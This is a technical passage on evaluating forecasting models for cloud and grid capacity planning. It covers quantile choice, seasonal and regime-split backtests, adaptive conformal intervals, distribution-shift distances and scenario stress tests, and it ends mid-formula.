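| Data | Model | MASE | Utilisation | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | ARIMA | 1.027 | 95.3% | 19.5% |
| Huawei | Chronos-2 | 0.752 | 95.4% | 18.7% |
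| Azure | Exponential smoothing | 0.981 | 93.0% | 12.2% |
| Azure | Chronos-2 | 0.690 | 93.0% | 13.4% |
| Borg, cluster d | ARIMA | 0.913 | 86.3% | 19.1% |
| Borg, cluster d | Chronos-2 | 0.702 | 86.4% | 16.7% |
| Borg, cluster e | Exponential smoothing | 0.987 | 63.7% | 3.8% |
| Borg, cluster e | Moirai 2 | 0.852 | 63.7% | 8.3% |

The pretrained models were 14–30% more accurate in every pair, but they had fewer violations in only two pairs, and only slightly fewer. In cluster e, Moirai 2 had more than twice as many violations as exponential smoothing. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Moirai 2 underestimating the combined peaks of machines whose load rises at the same time each day.

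Packing also makes median forecasts riskier. Suppose ten virtual machines share a server and each surges 10% of the time, independently. Each machine's median forecast contains no surge, but at least one machine is surging 65% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the median with other quantiles. Violation rates below 1% first appeared at the 0.8 quantile, and only for some models. They recommend quantiles of 0.8 or higher for critical services and 0.4 to 0.6 where cost matters most.

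These levels apply to each virtual machine, not to the whole server. If ten machines have independent, normally distributed loads with a standard deviation of 1, capacity equal to the sum of their 0.9 quantiles is 12.8 above the combined mean. The combined standard deviation is only 3.2, so demand would exceed that capacity about once in 40,000 steps. If the ten loads always rose together, demand would exceed it once in ten steps. The cost formula therefore has to use the distribution of the total load, which depends on how the individual loads move together.

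*CLOUDADV* (Bell, Carfi and colleagues, 2026) studies a slower decision, which is what size a virtual machine should be for the next day, week or month. The system takes the 95th percentile of past use or of forecast use, whichever is higher, adds headroom and shortlists sizes from half to double the current one. A language model then recommends a size. In a simulation with seven production machines, the monthly cost fell 52.9%, from $1,503 to $708. The most affected machine would have run short of capacity 1.5% of the time, or about two and a half hours a week.

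Forecast accuracy had little effect on the machine sizes the system recommended. For day-ahead forecasts of processor use, Chronos-2 had a MASE of 0.92 and TSMixer, trained separately for each machine, had 1.26. But the system recommended a smaller machine in 79% of cases with Chronos-2 and 75% with TSMixer. One reason is that machine sizes come in large steps. On a four-core machine, 95th percentiles of 30% and 40% translate to 1.4 and 1.9 cores with headroom, so a two-core machine is enough for either. A forecast error changes the recommendation only if it moves the percentile across a threshold, which is 42.5% in this example.

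The evidence is limited because six of the seven machines used on average only 2–10% of their processor capacity, so almost any sensible rule would have recommended smaller ones. The simulation also left out the cost of moving to a new machine. One machine ran short less than 0.1% of the time, but in the worst 5% of those minutes, demand exceeded its processor capacity by more than 85 percentage points.

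Some models don't output quantiles as high as an operator may need. *CENTILE* (2026) replayed next-hour capacity decisions on network traffic. Chronos-Bolt's highest quantile is 0.9, and with capacity set there, demand exceeded it 13.1% of the time. The paper's own model outputs a 0.95 quantile, which demand exceeded 4.7% of the time. An operator whose shortages cost 19 times as much as waste needs the 0.95 quantile. Toto 2.0 also stops at 0.9, so that operator would have to extend its distribution. CENTILE's model had shortages 9.0% of the time, compared with 20.5% for a moving-average rule that wasted about as much capacity.

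The strongest evidence that accuracy and service can conflict comes from spare parts. *Accuracy Is Not Service* (Chin, Cheng and Gunawan, 2026) compared 38 forecasting methods under one stocking rule on 20,330 real orders. An order counted as filled only if every part was in stock. Accuracy and service ranks had a correlation of −0.555, so the more accurate methods tended to fill fewer orders. Methods that forecast too high did better on service because they kept more stock, but a ranking by service alone ignores what that stock costs.

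Demand for these parts was zero in 70% of months, which is more like traffic to a rarely used cloud function than to a busy website. But the all-or-nothing condition is common in web services. If a page needs ten systems and each independently has enough capacity 99% of the time, the page loads about 90% of the time.

To compare models for capacity decisions, the operator can replay the decisions at each origin of a backtest, including the startup delay, and add up the cost of waste and shortages. If the costs are uncertain, the operator can adjust each model's quantile until every model leads to the same amount of waste, then compare the shortages. Both comparisons score every hour, not only bursts, so they avoid the forecaster's dilemma.

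### Traffic to AI services

Services that run large language models need expensive GPUs, and loading a model onto them can take a long time. *WarmServe* (2025) found that peak loads followed a periodic pattern in all four production traces it examined, although researchers often regard short bursts as unpredictable. Its system forecasts the peak for each time window and loads models onto GPUs in advance. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026) cites a reported 25% saving in GPU hours at Microsoft from SageServe, which scales capacity using forecasts.

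The capacity needed here depends on the length of requests as well as their number, because a request may need a few words of output or many pages. If requests fall by 10% while their average length doubles, the load rises by 80%. *OServe* (2026) therefore groups requests by input and output length and forecasts the number in each group for the next minute. *FREESH* (2025) forecasts four types of request for the next half-hour at five-second intervals, then plans for the highest rate in each five-minute period.

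Any system that waits for requests to arrive can fall behind during a surge. *TokenScale* (2025) abruptly raised traffic from one request per second to ten and found that scaling rules based on request counts lagged behind. This test measures how fast a system reacts. A forecast helps only if there is some sign of the burst beforehand.

Backtests in this field can be very short. FREESH trained its forecaster on one week of Azure logs, which is too short to capture changes like those reported in *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026). On the platform that paper studied, daily requests rose through mid-2025, peaked in late summer and autumn, and fell into early 2026. The number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) followed a similar but not identical path, and the mix of models and request types also changed. A forecaster that learned the ratio of tokens to requests from one week could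 therefore lead operators to provision the wrong number of GPUs months later, even if it predicted requests exactly.

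## Testing by season and operating regime

A backtest over a full year gives one average error unless the operator splits the errors into groups, such as weekdays and weekends, summer and winter, or calm and disturbed traffic. Splitting shows where a model is weak, but each group holds less data, and a group with thousands of hours may contain only one winter.

### Reporting errors by group

Forecast errors often differ in a regular way between groups known in advance from the calendar, such as hours of the day, weekdays and public holidays. In *Enhancing Energy System Models Using Better Load Forecasts* (2023), a grid operator's day-ahead forecasts of electricity demand are too low by 881 megawatt-hours on average. The shortfall is 7% larger at 6 a.m. and 34% larger at 7 p.m. The operator could remove this regular error by adding a correction for each hour, estimated from earlier data.

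A group's error depends on both the model and how hard the group is to forecast, so each group needs a baseline for comparison. The errors in this invented year of web traffic are in thousands of requests.

| Group | Days | Model's MAE | Weekly seasonal naive's MAE | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 261 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| Weekends | 104 | 2.4 | 2.0 | −0.20 |
| All days | 365 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 0.38 |

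The overall skill gives no hint that the baseline is better on weekends. If $r_g$ is the model's error divided by the baseline's error in group $g$, the overall ratio is

$$\frac{\mathrm{MAE}_{\text{model}}}{\mathrm{MAE}_{\text{baseline}}} = \sum_g v_g\, r_g$$

where $v_g$ is the group's share of the baseline's total error. Weekends make up 28% of the days here but only 17% of the baseline's error, so a poor result on them barely lowers the overall skill.

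With a one-week horizon, every forecast window contains a weekend, so the operator should group individual forecast hours rather than whole windows. With a horizon of a few hours, the operator can group whole windows. Windows that cross a boundary, such as Friday night into Saturday, then need their own group, because dropping them would hide the errors that occur while the pattern changes.

Testing more groups also produces more chance findings. For electricity prices, *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues, 2020) recommends running a separate Diebold–Mariano test for each of the 24 hours and counting the hours in which one model is significantly better. If the two models are equally good, 24 tests at the 5% level still produce 1.2 significant results on average. The operator should therefore fix the groups before the test and check any surprising result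 on later data. Plotting the errors of individual windows also helps, as *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* suggests, because a few windows with outliers or abrupt shifts can dominate a group's average.

### How many seasons a test must contain

A year of hourly data contains 365 daily cycles and 52 weekly ones, but only one yearly cycle. If model B beats model A from December to February, the reason may be the season, or an outage or large promotion during those months.

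Many tests cover less than a year. Lago and colleagues found that studies of electricity price forecasting typically test on four weeks, one from each season. They object that researchers can pick weeks that suit their model, and that one week rarely represents its season, since some winter weeks are sunny and windy and others are not. Four weeks also tend to miss rare conditions, such as maintenance at several power plants at once. An event that occurs on one day a year has only an 8% chance of falling within the four weeks. Lago and colleagues recommend testing on at least a full year, and their own benchmark uses two.

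A full year of testing gives a fair average over the seasons, but it cannot show that a difference between seasons will recur, because each winter counts as only one observation for that claim. The table shows how large the average winter gap between two models must be to reach significance at the 5% level in a standard $t$-test, as a multiple of the gap's standard deviation from one winter to the next.

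| Winters in the test | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 standard deviations |
| 3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 0.5 |

If B's winter lead averages 1 thousand requests with a standard deviation of 1 thousand, the operator needs seven winters. Counting wins gives a similar answer, because when two models are equally good, the chance that the same one wins every winter is 6% over five winters and 3% over six. The first fit also needs at least one earlier year, so six test winters require about seven years of data.

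Seasonal climate forecasters work under the same limit. *Impact of hindcast length on estimates of seasonal climate predictability* (Shi, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) examined eight climate models over the winters from 1960 to 2001. On 1 November of each year, the models forecast the winter average of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that strongly affects European weather. For one ECMWF model, the correlation between forecast and outcome was −0.42 over the first 20 years, 0.45 over the rest, and −0.12 over the whole period. With 20 winters, a correlation needs a magnitude above about 0.44 to be significant, so the first fell just short and the second just passed, with opposite signs. Shi and colleagues conclude that 20 winters are too few to assess this kind of skill.

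Few web services have seven years of comparable traffic. An operator with two or three years can report the gap for each winter separately and test the suspected cause in other months. If B seems better in winter because it handles Christmas promotions well, it should also be better during the promotions in May and September.

### Holidays and turns of the season

Public holidays are more numerous than winters, but they differ from one another. *Rule-based Autoregressive Moving Average Models for Forecasting Load on Special Days* (2018) identifies 24 special days in a one-year test on French electricity demand. These days can support a conclusion about special days as a class, but the daily pattern of demand varied from one to another, and demand on "bridging" days next to a holiday differed again. A one-year test has only one example of any particular holiday.

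A holiday's effect can also vary from year to year. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) separates holidays tied to a weekday from those tied to a date. Good Friday and Easter Monday have lowered German demand by a consistent amount. Labour Day, on 1 May, hardly lowered demand in 2016, when it fell on a Sunday. A model that ignored the holiday would have forecast that day well, but 1 May did not fall on a Sunday again until 2022.

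Holiday errors can be several times the usual size. In *Load Forecasting for Households and Energy Communities* (2025), a neural network's daily error for one group of households stayed around 10% on most days from October to mid-December and peaked over Christmas. It reached 36.6% on one day when the model forecast too much demand from noon to midnight. Because there are so few holidays to test on, the operator should list each holiday's error with its date and weekday instead of averaging them.

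The weeks when the season changes also deserve a separate group. When pupils return to the homework-help service in September, a three-week context window contains only summer traffic, so the model's errors may be concentrated in the first days of term. The school calendar defines this group in advance. For changes without a fixed date, such as the first cold spell of autumn, the operator can use a rule based on data available at the forecast origin, such as the previous week's average temperature. Each year of data provides only one start of term, just as it provides only one winter.

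### Electricity demand in the 2020 lockdown

Data from eight earlier springs did not prepare French electricity forecasters for spring 2020. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) fitted a standard model to national half-hourly demand from January 2012 to August 2019. The model, a type the French supplier EDF uses as its main forecasting tool, adds up smooth effects of temperature, time of year, weekday and recent demand. In the lockdown that began on 17 March 2020, demand fell, and the daily pattern on every day of the week came to resemble Saturday's.

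The table gives the mean absolute percentage error, which averages each error as a share of actual demand.

| Model | 1 Sept 2019 to 15 March | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Adaptive model, no break date | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Adaptive model, with break date | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| ARIMA | 4.10% | 5.44% | 5.59% |
| Standard model, every day a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |

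The standard model's error rose to 3.5 times its earlier level in the first month. The adaptive models use a Kalman filter, which revises the weight on each effect after every new observation. One version also allowed the weights to change abruptly at the start of the lockdown. Its error was 43% lower than the standard model's in the first month and 48% lower afterwards. The government had announced the lockdown date, but the operator of a web service often learns of a break only from the forecast errors. The adaptive model without a break date is a better guide to that situation, and its error was 24% lower than the standard model's in the first month.

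A backtest that ended in early March would have shown little advantage for an adaptive model, with an error of 1.26% against 1.39%. It would also have ruled out the model that treats every day as a Saturday. That model was worse than the standard one even in the lockdown, but when Obst and colleagues added it to a weighted combination of forecasts, the combination's error in the first month fell from 3.01% to 2.54%, because the Saturday model forecast too low while the others forecast too high.

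Italy had locked down a week earlier, so Obst and colleagues also adjusted the French model using the changes in Italian demand. Over the first two days, this lowered the RMSE from 3,005 to 1,984 megawatts. The improvement did not last, because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand. From mid-April, the model with the Italian adjustment had an error of 6.09%, about twice that of the standard model.

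How much accuracy fell depends on the error measure. ARIMA's percentage error rose from 4.10% to 5.44%, but its RMSE fell slightly, from 3,341 to 3,248 megawatts, because demand was lower. The comparison is also between a spring month and an autumn and winter, so part of the difference may be seasonal. The models received actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so every error in the table is smaller than it would have been in use.

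### Free flow, congestion and the change between them

Road traffic changes regime every day, whereas a lockdown is a single break. Cars move at about 65 mph until a road nears capacity, when speeds can fall to 10 to 20 mph within minutes. In *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three pretrained models on these shifts, using two standard sets of five-minute speed readings, METR-LA from Los Angeles and PEMS-BAY from the San Francisco Bay Area.

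The researchers selected the 50 sensors in each dataset with the most congestion in the training data, then drew 30 of them at random three times. They forecast up to an hour ahead from 14 hours of context and classified each forecast period by its actual speeds. A period counted as free flow if every reading was above 55 mph, as congestion if every reading was below 25 mph, and as transition otherwise.

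On PEMS-BAY, the error an hour ahead was about 3 mph overall, about 11 mph in transitions and 1.2 to 1.4 mph in free flow. These averages imply that transitions made up at most about a fifth of the periods but may have produced two thirds of the total error. On METR-LA, the pretrained models had errors of about 6 mph overall and 10 mph in transitions.

The models' uncertainty estimates failed in the same periods. Their 90% intervals covered close to 90% of outcomes in free flow, but in transitions on PEMS-BAY they covered 54.9% for Chronos-Bolt, 65.0% for Chronos and 71.6% for Moirai.

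### Intervals that adapt to recent misses

One possible remedy is adaptive conformal inference, which widens a model's intervals after they miss and narrows them after they succeed. It builds on conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from past errors. If 90% of a model's past errors were below 8 mph, then an interval of 8 mph on either side of the forecast will cover 90% of outcomes, provided that future errors resemble past ones. To cope with a changing process, Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the percentage vary:

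$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target share of misses, 0.1 for a 90% interval, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed at time $t$ and 0 otherwise. At each step the interval uses the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of past errors. Gibbs and Candès set the step size $\gamma$ to 0.005, so each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when one interval in ten misses.

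The method guarantees the right coverage in the long run, whatever process generates the data. The proof is short. Below $\alpha_t = 0$ the interval is infinitely wide, so it cannot miss and $\alpha_t$ rises again. Above 1 the interval is empty, so it always misses and $\alpha_t$ falls. Hence $\alpha_t$ stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives $\alpha_{T+1} - \alpha_1 = \gamma\sum_t(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$, and dividing by $\gamma T$ gives

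$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, the right-hand side is $181/T$. After a year of hourly forecasts, coverage must lie within about 2 percentage points of 90%, but after a 30-day month it could be off by 25 points. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. During the 2008 financial crisis, the intervals without adaptation failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive intervals kept their coverage near 90%.

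The guarantee applies to average coverage over time, so high coverage in one regime can offset low coverage in another. If transitions make up 18% of the periods and the intervals cover 55% of them, then 98% coverage in the other periods brings the average to 90%. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried a version that adapts separately in each regime. The table gives coverage during transitions for one-hour-ahead forecasts on PEMS-BAY, with a target of 90%.

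| Model | Original intervals | Adaptive | Adaptive, separately by regime | Mixed with past outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos | 65.0% | 65.5% | 67.9% | 76.7% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 54.9% | 56.1% | 57.5% | 71.2% |
| Moirai | 71.6% | 72.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% |

Neither adaptive version added as much as three points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the forecast. When a road is close to capacity, its speed an hour later will probably be either high or very low, so the true distribution has two peaks, but the models put a single interval between them.

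Suppose the speed an hour from now is equally likely to be near 15 mph or near 65 mph, with a standard deviation of 3 mph around each value. An interval from 30 to 50 mph covers almost no outcomes. Doubling its width, to 20–60 mph, raises the coverage to only 5%. To cover 90% of outcomes, a single interval has to run from 11 to 69 mph, a width of 58 mph, and most of the speeds in it almost never occur. Two 10 mph ranges, one around each peak, would cover the same share.

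The last column of the table shows a method that adds the missing peak. Wang and colleagues used the training data to compute how often each sensor's speed moved into each regime within an hour, given its current speed. They then replaced some of the model's sampled forecasts with past outcomes, replacing more where a change of regime was more likely. Coverage rose by up to 16 points.

The two-peak explanation is plausible, but the results do not prove it. Mixing in past outcomes also made the intervals about 50–80% wider, and coverage does not penalise width, so a comparison by pinball loss would be more convincing. Intervals that always lay between the peaks would cover far less than 55–72% of transitions, so many of the actual intervals must have contained one of the peaks. Adaptive intervals also need time to adjust, and Wang and colleagues tested 50 windows for each set of sensors. If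 the method made one update per window, the bound above would allow any coverage.

### Groups that depend on the outcome

Wang and colleagues assigned each period to a regime by the speeds that occurred in it, so the forecaster's dilemma applies. Suppose traffic in a certain free-flow state breaks down within the hour in 8% of cases. A perfectly calibrated 90% interval may then run from 56 to 68 mph and exclude every breakdown. If the periods are sorted by outcome, this calibrated interval covers 98% of the free-flow periods and none of the transitions.

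The study's baseline suggests how much of the problem comes from the grouping. It uses no forecasting model and draws its forecasts from the speeds that followed the current speed in the training data. Its intervals should be roughly calibrated if the test period resembles the training period. They covered 81.7% of the transitions on PEMS-BAY, so some shortfall is likely even for a sound forecast. The baseline's error in transitions was 11.05 mph, close to the pretrained models' 11.04 to 11.33 mph. An error of 11 mph therefore reflects the unpredictability of these periods more than the quality of the models. Chronos-Bolt's coverage shortfall of 35 points is still much larger than the baseline's 8.

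Grouping origins by the information available at the time of the forecast avoids the bias. One group could contain origins with a current speed between 25 and 55 mph, and another could contain origins in conditions that, in the training data, led to a regime change within the hour more than 20% of the time. These groups include the false alarms, where the road looked close to breaking down but did not. If the 90% intervals cover only 60% of outcomes in one of these groups, the model really is overconfident there.

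For the web service, the operator can group by the database's response time or by the share of failed requests at the origin. If no single measurement identifies the regime, a statistical model can infer it, but with a delay. *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (Yiu, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) tests a method of this kind on data that include hourly electricity demand. A single outlier can make such a model detect a new regime that does not exist, so the method collects a short batch of observations before it switches. A longer batch prevents more false switches but delays the detection of real changes. A backtest should use the label that was available at each origin, even if it lagged behind the true regime. Labels assigned afterwards from the whole series leak future information into the groups.

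### Measuring the size of a shift

A company that monitors many forecasts might prefer a warning before errors appear. A common approach is to measure how far the new data lie from the old and treat a larger distance as a greater danger. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) tested this approach in *Severe but Harmless*, using Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 on the same two speed datasets and on LargeST-SD, which contains vehicle counts from 716 sensors in San Diego at 15-minute intervals.

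Their main measure is the Wasserstein-1 distance. For two samples of equal size, it is easy to compute by hand: sort each sample and average the differences between values of the same rank. If weekday counts are 40, 60 and 80 and weekend counts are 35, 45 and 60, the distance is (5 + 15 + 20) / 3 = 13.3. In general, the distance is the area between the two cumulative distributions. If $F(v)$ is the share of weekday values at or below $v$, and $G(v)$ is the same share for weekends, then

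$$W_1 = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big|F(v) - G(v)\big|\, dv$$

In each dataset, the researchers compared weekends with weekdays, off-peak with peak hours, and a cluster of neighbouring sensors with the rest. The models forecast 12 steps ahead from 512 steps of context, and a window counted as a weekend window only if all 12 forecast steps fell on a weekend. The table gives the distance, in mph or vehicles, and the change in each model's MAE.

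| Dataset | Shift | Distance | Chronos-2 | TimesFM 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | Weekend | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| METR-LA | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| METR-LA | Other sensors | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| PEMS-BAY | Weekend | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| PEMS-BAY | Off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| PEMS-BAY | Other sensors | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| LargeST-SD | Weekend | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
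| LargeST-SD | Off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| LargeST-SD | Other sensors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

In every dataset, the off-peak hours had the largest distance, yet both models were more accurate there. San Diego weekends had the smallest distance in their dataset but the largest increase in error for Chronos-2. Across the nine comparisons, the rank correlation between distance and change in error was −0.47 (p = 0.20).

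The negative sign depends on which regime is the reference. The distance between peak and off-peak is the same in either direction. Chronos-2's error in San Diego was 34% lower off-peak than at peak, so it was 51% higher at peak than off-peak. If Bishi and colleagues had used off-peak hours and weekends as the references, six of the nine distances would be unchanged, but the corresponding changes in error would have the opposite sign.

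Some regimes are easier to forecast than others, so the researchers also measured the loss of skill relative to a historical average. The correlation then disappeared (+0.02). With only nine comparisons, though, a true correlation anywhere between about −0.65 and 0.7 would be compatible with that result. The San Diego weekends are the strongest evidence, because they still showed the largest loss of skill of the nine.

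### Why a level change does not raise the error

Bishi and colleagues explain the mismatch by the way these models process their input. Chronos-2 subtracts the mean $\bar x$ of the context window $x$, divides by its standard deviation $s_x$, forecasts from the resulting standardised window $z$, and then converts the forecast back. If $g$ is everything the network does in between, the forecast is

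$$f(x) = \bar x + s_x\, g(z), \qquad z = \frac{x-\bar x}{s_x}$$

Now multiply every value in the window by some $a > 0$ and add $b$. The mean becomes $a\bar x + b$ and the standard deviation becomes $a s_x$. The network's input does not change, because

$$\frac{(ax+b) - (a\bar x+b)}{a s_x} = \frac{x-\bar x}{s_x} = z$$

Its output $g$ is therefore also the same, and converting back gives

$$f(ax+b) = (a\bar x + b) + a s_x\, g(z) = a\big(\bar x + s_x\, g(z)\big) + b = a f(x) + b$$

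Suppose a regime differs from the reference only in level, so that the context and the outcome $y$ are both higher by $b$. The forecast rises by $b$ too, so the error does not change: $|(y+b) - (f(x)+b)| = |y - f(x)|$. But every quantile of the data has moved by $b$, so the Wasserstein distance from the reference is $|b|$, which can be arbitrarily large.

If a regime halves all values, the error also halves but stays the same relative to the traffic. Some of the large improvements in the table may therefore reflect lower traffic rather than better forecasts. In San Diego's off-peak hours, Chronos-2's MAE was 34% lower, but its error as a share of the traffic was 63% higher.

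The researchers tested whether the released models' forecasts scale and shift with the input. When they doubled the values in a real window, Chronos-2's forecasts doubled exactly. When they added 1,000 to every value, its MAE changed by 0.78%, a change they attribute to the model's low-precision arithmetic. TimesFM normalises with running averages, and its forecasts scaled and shifted as expected to within two parts in ten million.

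The argument requires the change to affect the context window and the outcome in the same way. If a large customer joins the web service just after the origin and adds 20 thousand requests to every hour, the context is still at the old level, so the forecast does not change and the error can grow by the full 20 thousand. The proof therefore applies only once a regime has lasted for at least the length of the context window.

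### Saturdays in San Diego

In San Diego, the weekend increase in error came mainly from Saturdays. Chronos-2's error was 67% higher on Saturdays than on weekdays but only 2% higher on Sundays, and TimesFM's was 34% higher on Saturdays and 10% lower on Sundays. Chronos-2's weekend increase grew with the forecast horizon and reached 51% three hours ahead.

The length of the context window is a likely reason. At 15-minute intervals, 512 steps cover 128 hours, or five days and eight hours. For a forecast made at 8:00 on a Saturday, the window starts at the beginning of Monday, so it contains five working days and no earlier Saturday. For a forecast made at 8:00 on Sunday, it includes all of Saturday. Bishi and colleagues tried shorter windows of 48 and 24 hours, which did not solve the problem, but they report none long enough to contain the previous Saturday. That would take about 770 steps,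 well within the limits of current models.

The failure changed the ranking of the six models. Kendall's tau between their weekday and weekend rankings was 0.333, so five of the 15 pairs changed order. Chronos-2 fell from second place to fifth, and the historical average (with an error of 21.6 vehicles) overtook both TimesFM (23.8) and Chronos-2 (26.1). In the other eight comparisons, tau was at least 0.867. Resampling whole days gave a 95% interval of 13% to 45% for the increase in Chronos-2's error. The interval for TimesFM was −2% to 20%, so its increase could be due to chance. All San Diego test days come from part of a single year.

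Several attempts to repair the failure did not work:

- The researchers added a small module to Chronos-2 that updates itself on each context window before forecasting. Its pinball loss fell by 13.1% on weekday validation data but rose by 8.3% on weekends, where the MAE went from 26.1 to 27.8. They had predicted in advance that it would reduce the weekend increase by at least a tenth.
- A context of 48 hours changed the weekend error by about 3%, upwards for Chronos-2 and downwards for TimesFM. With 24 hours, it rose to 29.8 and 33.2.
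- Graph WaveNet, a neural network for road traffic, had a weekend error of 24.7 when trained only on weekdays. With the same rescaling of each window that pretrained models use, the gap between weekdays and weekends narrowed, but the weekend error was 27.9.

Including weekends in the training data reduced the error. Graph WaveNet had an error of 15.6 when trained only on weekends, 15.4 when trained on an equally small random sample of all days, and 29.3 when trained on the same amount of weekday data. The weekday-only model therefore failed because its training data lacked weekends, not because it had too little data.

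The fix that worked for the pretrained models needs no training. A forecast's timestamp shows whether it falls on a weekend, so Bishi and colleagues chose the model with the lowest validation error for each part of the week. This rule selected Chronos-2 for weekdays and the historical average for weekends. Its error over the whole test period was 20.5, compared with 21.7 for Chronos-2 alone and 18.5 for Graph WaveNet trained on all days. A rule that separated Saturdays from Sundays might do better still, but the evidence for it comes from the test data, so a fair test would need new data.

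An operator can build the same rule from a backtest if it includes enough validation weekends to tell the models apart. A year of data provides enough weekends, but a similar rule for summer and winter would rest on one example of each.

### Distances between datasets

Other researchers have found that a distance between datasets does predict a pretrained model's error. Chen, Mehra and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Time-Series Dataset Similarity using Wasserstein Distance*, cut each dataset into windows of equal length and fitted a multivariate normal distribution to them, with a mean vector $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The distance $d$ between datasets $X$ and $Y$ is given by

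$$d^2 = \lVert \mu_X - \mu_Y \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_X + \Sigma_Y - 2\sqrt{\Sigma_X \Sigma_Y}\right)$$

The correlation between this distance and the loss of pretrained models on unfamiliar datasets was above 0.60.

Bishi and colleagues accept that result and attribute the difference to the kind of comparison. Chen and colleagues compared separate datasets, such as exchange rates, solar power and weekly electricity use, whose average values range from 0.1 to more than 400,000. Differences in level and scale probably contribute a great deal to the distance between these datasets. Regimes within one traffic network are much more alike, and the model removes most of the difference in level before it forecasts.

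Chen and colleagues' distance includes part of the temporal pattern, because the covariance matrix describes how values at different steps of a window move together. The distance in *Severe but Harmless* does not depend on the order of the readings. If the web service's busiest hour moves and the hourly counts only change places, that distance is exactly zero, however large the forecast errors become. The operator would find the change by comparing errors by hour of the day.

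## Stress tests with simulated surges and shifts

A backtest can score a model only on events that have already happened, and the next surge may be larger than any of them. If every year is equally likely to bring the biggest surge, the chance that next year's biggest surge will exceed all those in the last $n$ years is $1/(n+1)$. For a service with two years of data, that chance is one in three, and it is higher if traffic is growing. A backtest also cannot show how much worse the forecasts would have been if a past surge had been twice as large.

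In a stress test, the analyst adds an event of a chosen size and shape to a real stretch of the series and measures how the forecast error changes.

### Scenarios instead of random noise

The simplest stress tests corrupt values at random. *SynTSBench* (2025), for example, adds random noise and isolated outliers to artificial signals. Other tests delete random readings, which researchers call masking. TSRBench, which *SACQ* (2026) describes, adds spikes and level shifts of adjustable severity to a model's input.

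*Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (Zhao, Xu and Xue, October 2026) argues that independent noise and masking cannot represent most real failures. A real event has an onset, a peak and a decay. It can disturb the usual relationship between series, or cause readings to go missing just when the process changes.

Random noise and a surge can affect a forecast differently even when the total disturbance is equal. Suppose we add random noise with a standard deviation of 5 thousand requests to each of the last 24 hours. The average of the last six hours typically moves by only 2 thousand ($5/\sqrt{6}$), because positive and negative errors largely cancel. A surge that adds 10 thousand to each of those six hours has the same total squared change ($24 \times 5^2 = 6 \times 10^2 = 600$) but moves the average by the full 10 thousand. A model that smooths its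 recent input could therefore pass the noise test and still react badly to the surge.

An ordinary test case is a pair, the input $X$ and the target $Y$. Zhao and colleagues propose a test case with five parts:

- the altered input $\tilde X$
- the target $\tilde Y$, which may or may not differ from the original
- the scenario's parameters $\Theta$, such as the size and duration of a surge
- the operator $\phi$, the rule that makes the change, so that $\tilde X = \phi(X; \Theta)$
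- a difficulty level $\delta$, computed from the parameters

Publishing the parameters of each simulated case lets analysts report how error varies with them, for example with surge size, as well as the average error.

Their proposal requires parameters that experts in the field would recognise, that describe a mechanism, and that the analyst can combine into compound events. Difficulty should also rise predictably with the parameters, and this needs checking. In one set of five scenarios in *FinStressTS* (2026), a benchmark of artificial financial series, a simple autoregressive model had almost the same normalised error in the baseline scenario (0.797) as in the fifth (0.794), where the signal is weaker relative to the noise.

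Zhao and colleagues sort scenarios by whether the event is temporary or lasting and whether it affects one series or several. For the web service, a burst of requests could be a temporary event in one series. A faulty counter could cause a lasting change across several series if its errors spread to every system that uses its readings.

Zhao and colleagues argue against the view that such tests will become unnecessary once models pretrained on trillions of values have seen enough extreme events. They say that the next event may not resemble any past one, and that a good forecast of a known event does not show whether the model learned its mechanism or memorised it. An altered series is also new to a model that saw the original in training. These are good reasons to run the tests, but they are not evidence that larger models will fail them.

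### A surge of adjustable size

For the web service, a simple surge operator multiplies the series by a factor that rises and falls:

$$\tilde y_t = y_t\,(1 + a\,g_t)$$

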